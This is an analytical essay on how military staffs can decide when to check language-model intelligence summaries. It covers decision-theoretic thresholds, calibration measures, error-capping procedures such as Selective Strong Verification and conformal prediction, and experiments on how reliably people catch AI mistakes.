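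The Pentagon responded to CNN's story by saying it was committed to rigorous verification of intelligence, according to Europa Press' *EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia tras artículo de un plan* (2026). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has found reasons to doubt that the department can supervise its AI closely. Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the office overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI use each. Four said that no requirements for that use matched the department's Responsible AI tenets, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the outputs, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight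 Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

As of early December, no inspector general appears to have published findings on the ship or the Minab strike. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) lists a joint evaluation of how the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency integrated Maven, but that evaluation is classified and dates from 10 February, before both incidents.

### When each rule is right

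Suppose a staff acts on every claim unless a check stops it, and checks never reject true claims. Let q be the probability that a claim is false, r the share of false claims that a check catches, L the loss from acting on a false claim, and c the cost of a check, including any harm from delay. A check lowers the expected loss when:

> q × r × L > c

Checking everything is the best policy if this condition holds for every claim, and accepting everything is best if it holds for none. The next table shows how large L must be for the condition to hold when a check catches 90% of false claims.

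| Probability that a claim is false | Check if L is above, when c = 2 | Check if L is above, when c = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 222 |
| 2% | 111 | 1,111 |
| 0.1% | 2,222 | 22,222 |

In a decision to board a ship, where L is 100 and each check carries a loss of 2, the staff should check every claim if 10% are false and none if only 2% are. L might be only 1 for a wrong line in a supply memo, and then no error rate would justify the check.

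Most staffs handle both kinds of claim, so either rule will be wrong for some of them. A commander who must still choose one rule should compare the average value of a check with its cost. A few grave claims can account for most of that average value. Suppose 2% of claims are false, and an error would cause a loss of 1 for 99 claims in 100 and a loss of 20,000 for the other. Checks are then worth 3.6 per claim on average, so checking everything is better than checking nothing. Checking only the grave claim would be much better still, because it gives nearly all of the benefit with a hundredth of the checks.

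### Spreading the checkers thin

The analysis so far assumes that the effort and quality of each check do not depend on how many checks the staff makes. In practice, a command that orders its staff to check everything may get no extra people, and each check would then have to be shorter.

The ordinary check on the *Corvina* takes an hour and passes 10% of false claims. Suppose that a check lasting t hours passes a share of 10 to the power −t, so that a two-hour check passes 1% of false claims and a six-minute check passes 79%. A staff has 20 hours of checkers' time a night and 200 claims, each with a 4% chance of being false. The loss from acting on a false claim is 100 for each of the 20 grave claims and 1 for each of the 180 routine ones.

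| Policy | Time per check | False claims caught, out of 8 | Expected loss from errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | None | 0 | 87.2 |
| Check all 200 claims | 6 minutes | 1.6 | 69.3 |
| Check the 20 grave claims | 60 minutes | 0.7 | 15.2 |

Checking everything catches more than twice as many errors as checking only the grave claims, but leaves more than four times as much loss. A commander who judged the two policies by errors caught would choose the wrong one. The command would need ten times as many checkers to give every claim an hour.

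Six minutes may also be too short for a useful check. A checker who needs ten minutes just to find the right passage will catch nothing in six and can only sign off. If everyone must sign off 200 times a night, doing so could easily become a formality, as the B2 rating apparently did among Army officers.

Something similar has happened in Pentagon weapons testing, where Hegseth cut nearly 100 civilian posts from the office that oversees it. The remaining staff took on more programs, or programs outside their expertise. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) quotes GAO's conclusion that the cuts "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight".

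### When a simple rule beats a finer one

The result of 15.2 assumes that the staff can tell which claims are grave. If it recognises only some of them and uses its other checks on routine claims, the loss rises. Choosing which claims to check is still better than checking everything as long as the staff checks at least five of the 20 grave claims. Scattered mistakes about the stakes are therefore a weak argument for checking everything.

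Overconfidence is a much better argument for a fixed rule. In the earlier example of overconfident scores, boarding unchecked at a supposed 99% had an expected loss of 20 instead of 1, because only 80% of the allegations were true. The rule "always check before boarding" has a loss of 2 whether or not the 99% is right, so it is the better policy if there is more than about a 5% chance that the staff's probabilities are as bad as in that example. People and models are often overconfident, so the chance could easily be higher than 5%.

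A Bayesian can answer that the officer should have included this doubt in the estimate from the start. With a 5% chance that the true figure is 80%, the officer's overall probability falls from 99% to about 98%, the point at which checking becomes worthwhile. The arithmetic is correct, but the officer has to admit the doubt when everyone in the room wants to act. The probabilities also have to be kept up to date. If a command replaces its models within a month of each new release, as Hegseth wants, the old probabilities may not fit the new model, but an order to check before boarding still applies.

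A fixed rule for grave actions adds little loss. The Bayesian officer should check the *Corvina* in nearly every real case, so when there is time for a perfect check, requiring someone to check the decisive claim before any boarding adds a loss of at most 2. The rule doesn't apply to routine summaries, so the checkers can spend a full hour on the boarding. It is narrower than the senators' standard, which covers every disseminated product, and Hegseth could accept it without slowing most of the department's work.

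Emergencies like the convoy's need an exception, but an officer who wants to board the ship can always say it is about to escape. A command could require a second officer who did not help plan the boarding to agree that there is no time for a check.

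## Limiting errors without estimating how often they occur

The rule "always check before boarding" needs no probabilities, but it requires a person to check every boarding claim, however strong the evidence. Some statistical procedures need neither probability estimates nor a check of every claim. The staff chooses the largest share of false claims it will tolerate accepting unchecked, such as 5%, and the procedure adjusts its standard for acceptance as checks reveal which claims were true.

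The argument for this approach is that every number in the Bayesian calculation may be wrong. The officer's prior for the *Corvina* is 1%, but the correct figure could be 0.1% or 5%, and there are too few boardings to reveal the mistake. An adversary who learns which documents the model misreads can also plant more of them. A procedure that responds to errors as they are found doesn't require anyone to know which of these has happened.

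### Cheap signals that a claim may be wrong

Each procedure starts from a score that takes little effort to produce. The simplest is *stated confidence*, where the staff asks the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. The score can also come from the probabilities the model computes for each fragment of text it writes, although some commercial services withhold them. Other options are to have a second model judge the answer or to count how often one model's repeated answers agree.

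*Semantic entropy* refines this count by grouping answers that mean the same thing in different words. If pₖ is the share of answers with meaning k, then:

> Semantic entropy = −Σₖ pₖ × ln pₖ

Suppose a staff asks a language model ten times what the *Corvina* loaded. If six answers name machine parts, three name chemical drums and one names pump housings, the entropy of the answers is 0.90. It would be 2.30 if all ten answers differed and 0 if all ten agreed. The *Corvina* figures and worked examples in this section are illustrative.

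An entropy of zero means that the model's answers are consistent, but they may be consistently wrong. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) found that repeated answers all had the same meaning for 39% of the wrong answers on a set of ambiguous trivia questions and for 99% on a set of financial summaries. The financial texts contained similar fictional names and nearby figures, which made it easy to make mistakes like placing the *Corvalis*'s chemical drums aboard the *Corvina*, and repeating the question would rarely have exposed such a mistake.

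Judges can also give scores that are too high. In tests by Hajihashemi and Shen, two small models scored solutions to mathematics problems and gave the wrong ones an average of about 0.83 out of 1.

### Calibration error and sharpness

To measure *calibration error*, an evaluator sorts claims into bands by score, finds the gap in each band between the average score and the share of claims that are true, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more claims. Sharpness is again the average distance of the scores from 50%. The *Brier score* combines the two qualities in one number, the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower is better.

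A fourth measure, AUROC, describes ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average. The table compares three scorers on 100 claims, 50 of them true.

| Scorer | Scores | Calibration error | Sharpness | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 50% for every claim | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
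| Calibrated and fairly sharp | 90% for 50 claims (45 true), 10% for 50 (5 true) | 0 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Overconfident | 99% for 50 claims (35 true), 1% for 50 (15 true) | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.70 |

The overconfident scorer is the sharpest of the three, but its Brier score is worse than the vague scorer's. A staff could still use it by learning to read its "99%" as 70%. No such correction can make a scorer with an AUROC of 0.5 useful, because the items it scores high are no more likely to be correct than those it scores low.

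Current models vary widely on these measures. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and recorded their stated confidence. Someone who guessed at random among the four options and always stated 25% confidence would have a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, close to a human volunteer's 0.105, but five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026) found that models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones.

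### The signals on unfamiliar topics

Confidence signals can fail on specialist medical questions. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Qwen2.5-32B on three sets of medical questions. A signal from the model's token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.78 and 0.89 on the two standard sets, but 0.51, close to chance, on the specialist set. In a smaller sample of specialist questions, agreement between repeated answers had an AUROC of only 0.52, because the model often gave the same wrong answer every time. The best of five methods of correcting the scores reached only 0.507 on specialist questions.

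Newer and larger models had the same difficulty. The next table gives the AUROC of their stated confidence, measured on 200 questions per set.

| Model | Standard exam | Specialist questions | Specialist questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0.87 | 0.61 | 57.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.54 | 0.41 | 41% |
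| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 30.5% |

She and her colleagues studied when a model should look up documents before answering. On the specialist questions, always looking up documents raised Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy from 15% to 26%, while using the model's confidence to decide when to look them up captured almost none of that gain. They recommend always retrieving documents when nobody knows how reliable the model's confidence is on the subject. By the same reasoning, a staff facing a new topic should check every important claim rather than use the model's confidence to choose which ones to check. However, exam questions differ from intelligence summaries, and the specialist set was harder as well as less familiar.

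Other results are milder. *CALIBER* (2026) trains a model to state its confidence before and after reasoning. This improved calibration on two sets of questions unlike the training data, although calibration on such questions remained difficult. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tests a method based on agreement between answers. When the test questions were in different languages from the calibration data, the method's calibration error was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for token probabilities. Separate assessor models did worse: according to *Confidence Before Answering* (2026), their gains in calibration did not consistently carry over to computer code and factual questions outside their training.

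Changing the model can also change which signal works. Pawar and colleagues tested a variant of semantic entropy that accounts for how similar the answers are. On the financial summaries, its AUROC was 0.47 with GPT-4.1-mini and 0.75 with GPT-5.4. A staff that changed models would have to retest its signals.

### Selective Strong Verification

A procedure that caps errors therefore can't assume that its scores are calibrated. Kiyani and colleagues designed Selective Strong Verification for scores that may not be. It keeps the two thresholds from their theorem for calibrated scores, and people still check the claims that fall between them, but it moves the thresholds in response to mistakes. People also check a small random share of the claims above the upper threshold (the accept region) and below the lower one (the reject region), and their finding determines whether each of those claims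 is accepted.

Without the random checks, a model that became overconfident could put nearly every claim above the upper threshold, and no one would find out that many were false.

The upper threshold moves only when a check finds a false claim:

> New threshold = old threshold + η × (M − α) / q

Here α is the cap on wrong acceptances and η is the step size. M is 1 if the false claim's score was above the threshold and 0 otherwise. The term q is the probability that a claim in that region goes to a person, so it equals 1 between the thresholds. The lower threshold has its own cap on wrongly rejected claims and moves in the same way when a check finds a true claim. Another rule keeps the upper threshold from falling below the lower one.

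Suppose the cap is 5%, the step size is 0.01, the upper threshold is 0.90, and people randomly check 10% of the claims in the accept region. They find that a claim with a score of 0.95 is false. The threshold rises by 0.01 × 0.95 / 0.10 = 0.095, to 0.995. If the false claim had instead scored 0.60, in the middle region, the threshold would have fallen by 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005.

The rise is so large because the staff checks only 10% of the claims that score above the threshold, so each false claim it catches represents about ten that scored that high. The upward and downward moves balance when exactly 5% of false claims score above the threshold. If more do, the threshold rises on average and the staff accepts fewer claims.

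### What the theorem guarantees

Kiyani and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of false claims that the procedure accepts is no more than α + Δ, where:

> Δ = (1 + 2η/q) / (ηN) + √[2 ln(4/δ) / (Nq)] + ln(4/δ) / (3Nq)

N is the number of false claims so far, and q is now the smallest of the random-check probabilities. The only randomness in the proof is in which claims the procedure checks, so the claims can arrive in any order, on any subject, and even from someone trying to defeat the procedure.

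The margin Δ shrinks slowly, however. The next table uses the same settings as the example, with δ at 5%.

| False claims so far | Guaranteed upper limit on the share accepted |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 48% |
| 10,000 | 16% |
| 100,000 | 8% |

A staff would need a great many false claims for the guarantee to come close to 5%. Checking more of the accepted claims at random would tighten the guarantee but take more of the checkers' time.

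The procedure did much better in experiments than the theorem guarantees. One experiment used mathematics problems at three levels of difficulty. GPT-4o-mini wrote the solutions, DeepSeek-Chat scored them, and GPT-4o did the strong check by comparing the solutions with the known answers. With both caps at 5%, the procedure accepted between 4.7% and 5.3% of the wrong solutions and rejected between 4.3% and 4.7% of the right ones.

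Kiyani and colleagues also tested it on small Sudoku puzzles, where a model proposed one digit at a time.

| Method | Puzzles solved | Strong checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Check every step | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| Caps of 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Caps of 10% | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| No strong checks | 33.6% | 0 |

Caps of 1% thus avoided almost half of the checks and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. The reduction in checks was smaller on the hardest mathematics problems, where the scores were least sharp. The procedure reached 60% accuracy on those problems with 2 checks per problem, while checking everything reached 63.5% with 2.8 checks.

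Hajihashemi and Shen got worse results from the same procedure when they used weaker judges and alternated blocks of easy and hard problems. The cap was 20%, but across four sets of problems the procedure accepted between 26% and 84% of the wrong answers. These were runs of only a few hundred problems, so the margin Δ may well have been large enough to allow these rates. Their own method stayed below 20% on all four sets. It both switches between judges and uses agreement between answers, so the improvement may not come from the switching alone.

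The theorem also assumes that the strong check is infallible. A military staff's ordinary check on the *Corvina* passes 10% of false allegations. If the procedure accepts 5% of false allegations unchecked and sends the rest to that check, another 9.5% will get through. The staff will then accept 14.5% of false allegations, although the rate it records is 5%.

### Conformal prediction for factual claims

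*Conformal prediction* sets its threshold in advance, using past cases with known answers. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) describes how Mohri and Hashimoto adapted it in 2024 to text from language models. A program splits the text into claims, gives each one a risk score, and keeps only those that score at or below the threshold.

Suppose a staff has 99 old summaries and knows which claims in them were false. For each summary, the staff works out how strict the filter must be to remove every false claim. It then ranks the 99 results from least to most strict and sets the threshold at the 90th. If a new summary is like the old ones, the strictness it needs is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so the chance that every claim left after filtering is true is at least 90%.

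"Like the old ones" means that the old and new summaries must be *exchangeable*, so that shuffling them together would not change the probability of any result. A thousand routine manifests followed by one report of nuclear components would probably violate this condition. Selective Strong Verification doesn't require exchangeability, because it keeps adjusting, but it does require a steady supply of checks.

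The filter can also delete many true claims. In *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested it on answers to medical questions, most of them written by older GPT models. When the target was for 80% of answers to contain no false claims, the basic method met the target but kept only 6% of the claims. Their improved method, which combines scores from three models, kept 71% at the same target and 30% when they raised the target to 95%.

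Deleting claims is risky in intelligence work because omissions can mislead. If the filter removed the sentence about the customs inspection from a summary on the *Corvina*, the commander would get the wrong impression even if every remaining sentence were true. A staff should probably use the filter to choose which claims a person checks, and leave every claim in the text until that check is done.

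### When the average hides a bad topic

Both methods control an average. Suppose a staff receives 1,000 false summaries, 900 on familiar topics and 100 on a rare one. If it accepts 10 of the 900 and 40 of the 100, it has accepted 50, exactly 5% of the total. The acceptance rate is 1.1% on familiar topics and 40% on the rare one.

Selective Strong Verification can end up in this pattern without breaking its guarantee. It applies one pair of thresholds to every topic, and the familiar topics supply nine-tenths of the false summaries that move the upper threshold. If the model is overconfident only on the rare topic, good results on the familiar topics offset the errors there. Kiyani and colleagues concede that their guarantees hold "only in a marginal sense, averaged over all rounds", because the decision depends only on the score, not on the content of the claim. They see this as a modelling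 choice that later work could change.

Noh and colleagues found milder versions of the same problem in the basic conformal method. When the target was to keep 80% of answers free of false claims, the method did so for 84% of low-risk medical answers but only 73% of high-risk ones. For short biographies, the figures were 85% for the people whose pages had the most views and 74% for those whose pages had the fewest.

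One response is to give each topic its own threshold. Noh and colleagues did this for medical risk groups, and between 79% and 80% of the answers in each group were then free of false claims. However, an exact guarantee for each individual prompt is impossible with finite data unless one makes strong assumptions, as *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) points out.

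Separate thresholds can require many more checks. Suppose the score on the rare topic ranks claims no better than chance, as was nearly true of stated confidence on the specialist medical questions. The procedure then accepts true and false summaries at the same rate, so lowering the share of false summaries it accepts from 40% to 5% also lowers the share of true ones to 5%. If people check every summary the procedure doesn't accept, they must check 950 of every 1,000 on that topic instead of 600.

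A 5% cap for every topic might not reduce the total number of errors. The procedure could now accept 45 of the 900 false summaries on familiar topics and 5 on the rare topic, which again makes 50. Both groups would then have the same error rate, which is better if mistakes on the rare topic are more serious. To also keep the old 1.1% rate on familiar topics, the staff would have to do the extra checks on the rare topic without cutting back on the others.

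Each topic also needs its own evidence. With only 100 false summaries on the rare topic, the margin Δ is above 100%, so the guarantee for that topic is empty. The conformal method needs at least 19 past summaries in each group for a 5% error limit and 99 for a 1% limit. Somebody must also define the groups in advance. A report of nuclear components on a Chinese freighter could belong with shipping manifests, where the model does well, or with weapons programs, where it might not. (Whether a staff can learn the error rate for a new topic at all is a question for Bayesians too.)

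If the new cases differ from the old ones in a measurable way, the staff can give more weight to the past cases that resemble them. Noh and colleagues tried this with a method calibrated on easy medical questions and tested on hard ones. Without the reweighting, the share of answers free of false claims dropped to between 82% and 88% in the three risk groups, below the 90% target. Reweighting raised it to between 89% and 94%, but in the medium-risk group the share of claims kept fell from 55% to 27%.

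### Questioning the model about one claim

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* offers a separate guarantee for each false claim. In computer science, an *interactive proof* is an exchange in which a limited verifier questions a much more powerful prover about a claim. The verifier accepts the claim only if the answers pass checks that a false claim would probably fail.

In the paper's example, a conference organiser receives a schedule from an LLM, along with the claim that it contains no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as no overlap between sessions with the same speaker, then draws requirements at random and compares the model's answers with fixed records. If the list has J requirements and the schedule has a conflict, each correct check has at least a 1/J chance of finding it, however persuasive the model's answers are.

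Let q be the largest probability that a correctly executed check passes a false claim, and c the smallest probability that the person executes the check correctly. The organiser starts with an evidence value of 1 and, after each passed check, multiplies it by:

> 1 / [1 − c × (1 − q)]

The organiser rejects the claim if any check fails and accepts it once the value reaches 1/δ. The probability of ever accepting a false claim is then at most δ. For example, with q at 50%, c at 95% and δ at 5%, the value must reach 20. Each pass multiplies it by about 1.9, so the organiser needs five passes.

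A series of small checks can be safer than one big one if people make fewer mistakes on small tasks. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* compares two ways of checking a matrix multiplication that take the same total effort. A person who redoes the whole calculation would accept a false result up to 6.2% of the time, while five short randomised checks lower that limit to 3.3%. These figures depend on assumptions about how hard each task is. The paper's simulations used language models in both roles, so they don't measure how reliably people carry out such checks.

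The method works poorly when each check has little chance of finding the error. If one of 20 requirements is false, the organiser needs 59 random draws to reach the 5% limit, and would do better to check all 20 once. The method also needs a claim that breaks down into parts that a person can check against reliable records. "The *Corvina* called at these 20 ports on these dates" meets this condition, but "The *Corvina* is carrying prohibited cargo" does not, because no list of documents is certain to contain a contradiction if the claim is false. The model's explanation of its reasoning may suggest where to look, but the paper does not count it as evidence.

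### Choosing the cap

All the caps on wrong acceptances count errors equally, however much harm they do. If the 50 false summaries that the staff accepted each put a wrong line in a supply memo, at a loss of 1, the total loss is 50, but if each led to the boarding of a harmless ship, at a loss of 100, the total is 5,000. The staff could run a separate procedure with a stricter cap for boardings, but it would have few false claims to work with, so its guarantee would be weak.

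The staff would also have to decide how strict the cap should be. A 5% cap means that the staff accepts at most 5% of false claims, but a commander needs to know what share of accepted claims are false. In the earlier example of 10,000 freighters with a 1% prior, the summaries contain 90 true allegations and 198 false ones. If the procedure accepts 80% of the true allegations and 5% of the false ones, the staff will board 72 guilty ships and about 10 innocent ones. About 12% of these unchecked boardings are mistakes, but boarding without a perfect check is worthwhile only if fewer than 2% are.

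To bring the figure down to 2%, the staff would need a cap of about 0.7%. With a 20% prior, the same 10,000 freighters would produce 1,800 true allegations and 160 false ones, and a cap of 18% would be strict enough. The right cap for the same model and decision therefore varies by a factor of about 25 with how common guilty ships are. An officer who distrusts the prior too much to use Bayes' rule still needs the prior to judge whether a 5% cap is strict or lax.

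## Whether staff officers check and trust as the theory assumes

Error caps, fixed rules and the Bayesian method all depend on a person who examines a claim and decides whether it is true. The *Corvina* calculations assume that this person's ordinary check confirms 95% of true allegations and 10% of false ones, however tired the checker is and however many recent claims were false. People who favor training and work design regard this as the weakest assumption in the calculation. They think an officer's care depends mostly on training, workload and tools, and very little on a calculated threshold.

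### From reliability to fit

In the US Army War College commentary *From Reliability to Fit*, Pfaff (2026) argues that militaries ask too narrow a question when they ask whether an AI model is reliable. A staff thinks with people, software, maps and routines together, so Pfaff would judge how well the whole arrangement fits its surroundings. In each decision cycle, commanders would ask whether the arrangement picks out the relevant information and explains it plausibly, and whether the staff changes its mind when events contradict its view.

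The argument is strongest for plans and predictions of enemy intent, which nobody can verify in advance. Pfaff concedes that asking about reliability "works reasonably well" when a model summarises information. This applies to whether the *Corvina* has prohibited cargo aboard, because somebody can open the crates. But the same sentence of a summary might add that the ship's owner intends to arm a militia, which is harder to verify.

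A staff can't use fit to decide how much to check tonight. An officer could accept the whole commentary and still not know whether to telephone the port. The commentary is more useful on attention. Pfaff adopts John Zerilli and colleagues' claim that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop watching it.

Taken literally, that claim is often wrong. Suppose 10% of a model's claims are false and checkers miss 10% of those, so 10 false claims in every 1,000 get through. (All the worked examples and *Corvina* figures in this section are illustrative.) If only 1% of a better model's claims are false and its bored checkers miss half of those, 5 get through. Even if the checkers missed all of them, 10 would get through, the same as before. The greater danger is that a staff with a better model starts using its summaries for more serious decisions.

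### Can a trust score set the level of checking?

In *Trust but Verify*, an Air University paper, Air Force officer Perry (2026) tries to quantify trust in a language model by judging its character, competence and control, as if it were a junior lieutenant. The framework's 22 measures have weights from 0.8 to 1.5. Factual accuracy under misleading questions has a weight of 1.5, resistance to hallucination 1.4, emotional awareness 1.0 and privacy 0.8.

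A staff can't work out how much to check from a weighted total of this sort. Suppose one model scores 90 out of 100 for resistance to hallucination and 60 for emotional awareness, while another scores 80 and 74. Both have a weighted total of 186 on these two measures. If the hallucination scores are simply the percentage of answers without a fabrication, the second model fabricates twice as often. An officer reading about the *Corvina* should care about that difference and ignore emotional awareness. To set a level of checking from the total, the staff would have to record how often claims from models with that total turn out false, and it could then use that record directly, without the total.

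Perry did not calculate totals because the measures use incompatible scales. Instead, the paper ranks models on each measure and gives more attention to the heavily weighted ones. It has no data for transparency or accountability, and the models it ranks, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, are now very old. The framework may still help a command choose between models, which is closer to Perry's stated purpose of guiding experiments and procurement.

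### Calibrated trust

In *Trust in Automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See called trust *calibrated* when it matches what a system can do. People who trust a system too much rely on it beyond its abilities, and those who trust it too little ignore it when it would help. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) apply this idea to chatbots in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*.

Calibrated trust is different from the calibration of a model's scores. An officer who has learned that answers a model scores at 99% are right about 70% of the time has calibrated trust in a badly calibrated model. The reverse also happens. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew,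 under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

Trust can also depend on factors unrelated to whether a claim is true. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. The officers trusted AI more when it had a non-lethal purpose, humans kept some control, and there was international oversight. These are sensible reasons to approve of a system, but an officer who approves of it still needs to know how often its summaries are wrong.

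Ryser and colleagues surveyed 192 people online, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their use of language models from December 2024 to January 2025. Of the 187 who used such models, 38% said they always verified the output, 51% selectively, and 11% never. One participant came close to the Bayesian rule without calculating, and was more likely to verify an answer if a mistake would matter more, if the answer seemed less logical, or if the participant knew less about the subject.

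Another participant said, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but gave a figure of 70–80% when the information had to be correct. In Bayesian terms this is a mistake, because higher stakes should change the threshold for acting, not the probability. The participant may still check at the right times. But if a staff asked this person for the probability that a sentence was correct, the answer would vary with how the sentence was to be used, and the staff would then count the stakes twice, once in the probability and again in the threshold.

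The 38% is probably too high, because some of the people who said they always verified output also said they relied on the model's summaries uncritically. Ryser and colleagues cite a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees had relied on output without checking it. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, found that participants checked less when the stakes were low, which is sensible, but also when they were in a hurry. One said, "When I am rushing, I am more mindless". Participants might keep approving actions and asking for fixes while checking only that the result seemed plausible, so they would appear in a log of the session as involved at every step.

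### Experiments with soldiers

Kahn and colleagues measured behaviour instead of asking about it. In May 2025, they showed pictures of aircraft to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and gave them 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether each aircraft was friendly or hostile. Each cadet then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change the answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right.

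Kahn and colleagues drew their comparison group from an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, which Horowitz and Kahn published in 2024. They used the 702 participants who had attended university and were no older than 25. In the full experiment, people who knew a little about AI tended to trust it too much, while those who knew more were better calibrated. The table gives the results for the easier pictures, where participants could see enough to find the right answer themselves.

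| Result with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer, as a share of all rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to a wrong answer, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted for background) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to a correct answer, as a share of all rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The first row is the main result, but the second is closer to a false-confirmation rate because it leaves out the rounds in which the AI was right. The third row is the paper's measure of *algorithm aversion*, the rejection of good advice from a machine. It looks alarming but probably overstates the aversion. The number of rounds counted is almost exactly the number of easy rounds with AI advice, so the measure seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's correct first answer and the cadet had no reason to switch.

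Cadets switched almost twice as often when they read that the source had been tested extensively (8.5% against 4.6%), while matched members of the public barely reacted. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of calibrated trust. It is a good habit, but it could not have helped in this experiment because well-tested and poorly tested sources were wrong equally often.

The experiment doesn't establish that training caused the difference between the cadets and the public. The cadets volunteered, took the test three years after the public did, and were better at recognising the aircraft in practice rounds, although the adjusted figures account for that last difference. Horowitz told Defense One (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026) that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now". The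 participants also committed to an answer before they saw any advice, whereas an officer who reads a summary first has no answer of their own to defend.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports a larger experiment with 2,015 Israeli military personnel and a replica of a real targeting system, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike if the information came from human intelligence officers than if it came from the AI system, especially when many civilians might die. Shereshevsky, who ran the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that they found no evidence of automation bias, or excessive trust in the system.

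These results are compatible with the West Point ones because the Israeli experiment compared trust in machines with trust in people. An officer can trust a machine less than a colleague and still accept most of its false claims. It is also unclear how closely people under observation behave as they would in a war. A reader commenting at Schneier on Security pointed out that the study itself mentions reports of operators in Gaza approving an AI system's targets in as little as 20 seconds, though Kahn and colleagues think the early reporting on those approvals was probably wrong.

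### Faster answers from a summarising tool

The experiment closest to actual summary work is a German one, reported by Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*. Soldiers had 30 minutes to answer an imaginary commander's questions using 50 news articles about the 2017 poison gas attack in Khan Shaykhun, Syria. Fourteen of them could use deepCOM, a tool with a language model that searched and summarised the articles and gave full references. The other 15 had ordinary keyword search. Seven experienced analysts had supplied the reference answers, working without AI or a time limit, and took almost four hours on average.

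The group with AI scored 18.2 points on average and the other group 11.5. Their probability judgements were also closer to the experts', by about a fifth of a step on a five-step scale. Better-informed officers may therefore supply better probabilities for the Bayesian method. The advantage was clear for short factual questions, such as who controlled the town, but not for questions that needed an argument. The AI group was no more confident in its judgements than the other group, so the tool did not appear to inflate confidence.

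Nitzl and colleagues planted no errors in the summaries, so their experiment shows that such a tool can help hurried soldiers but not whether they would notice its mistakes. There seems to be no published experiment that measures how often intelligence officers catch planted errors in language-model summaries. The best substitutes come from medicine and laboratory tasks.

### How often people catch a machine's mistakes

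*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
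| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the best group got more than half of these cases wrong, although the evidence was no less clear than before. Language models can have a similar effect. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which a language model's wrong advice biased physicians' diagnoses.

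Other results are more encouraging. *For the record*, a review of speech-recognition software for medical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, though it adds that omissions may be particularly hard to spot. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, a classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who did not. This suggests that the physicians with help weren't simply copying the chatbot, though the comparison did not test how they responded to wrong advice.

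The Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* describes flight crews who followed false cues from an automated aid and talked less with each other before deciding than crews with a paper checklist. This undermines the assumption that two checks by a staff are independent. Two independent checks that each miss 10% of false claims together miss only 1%. If the second checker relaxes after seeing the first one's signature and misses half of the false claims that remain, the two together miss 5%.

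### When errors are rare

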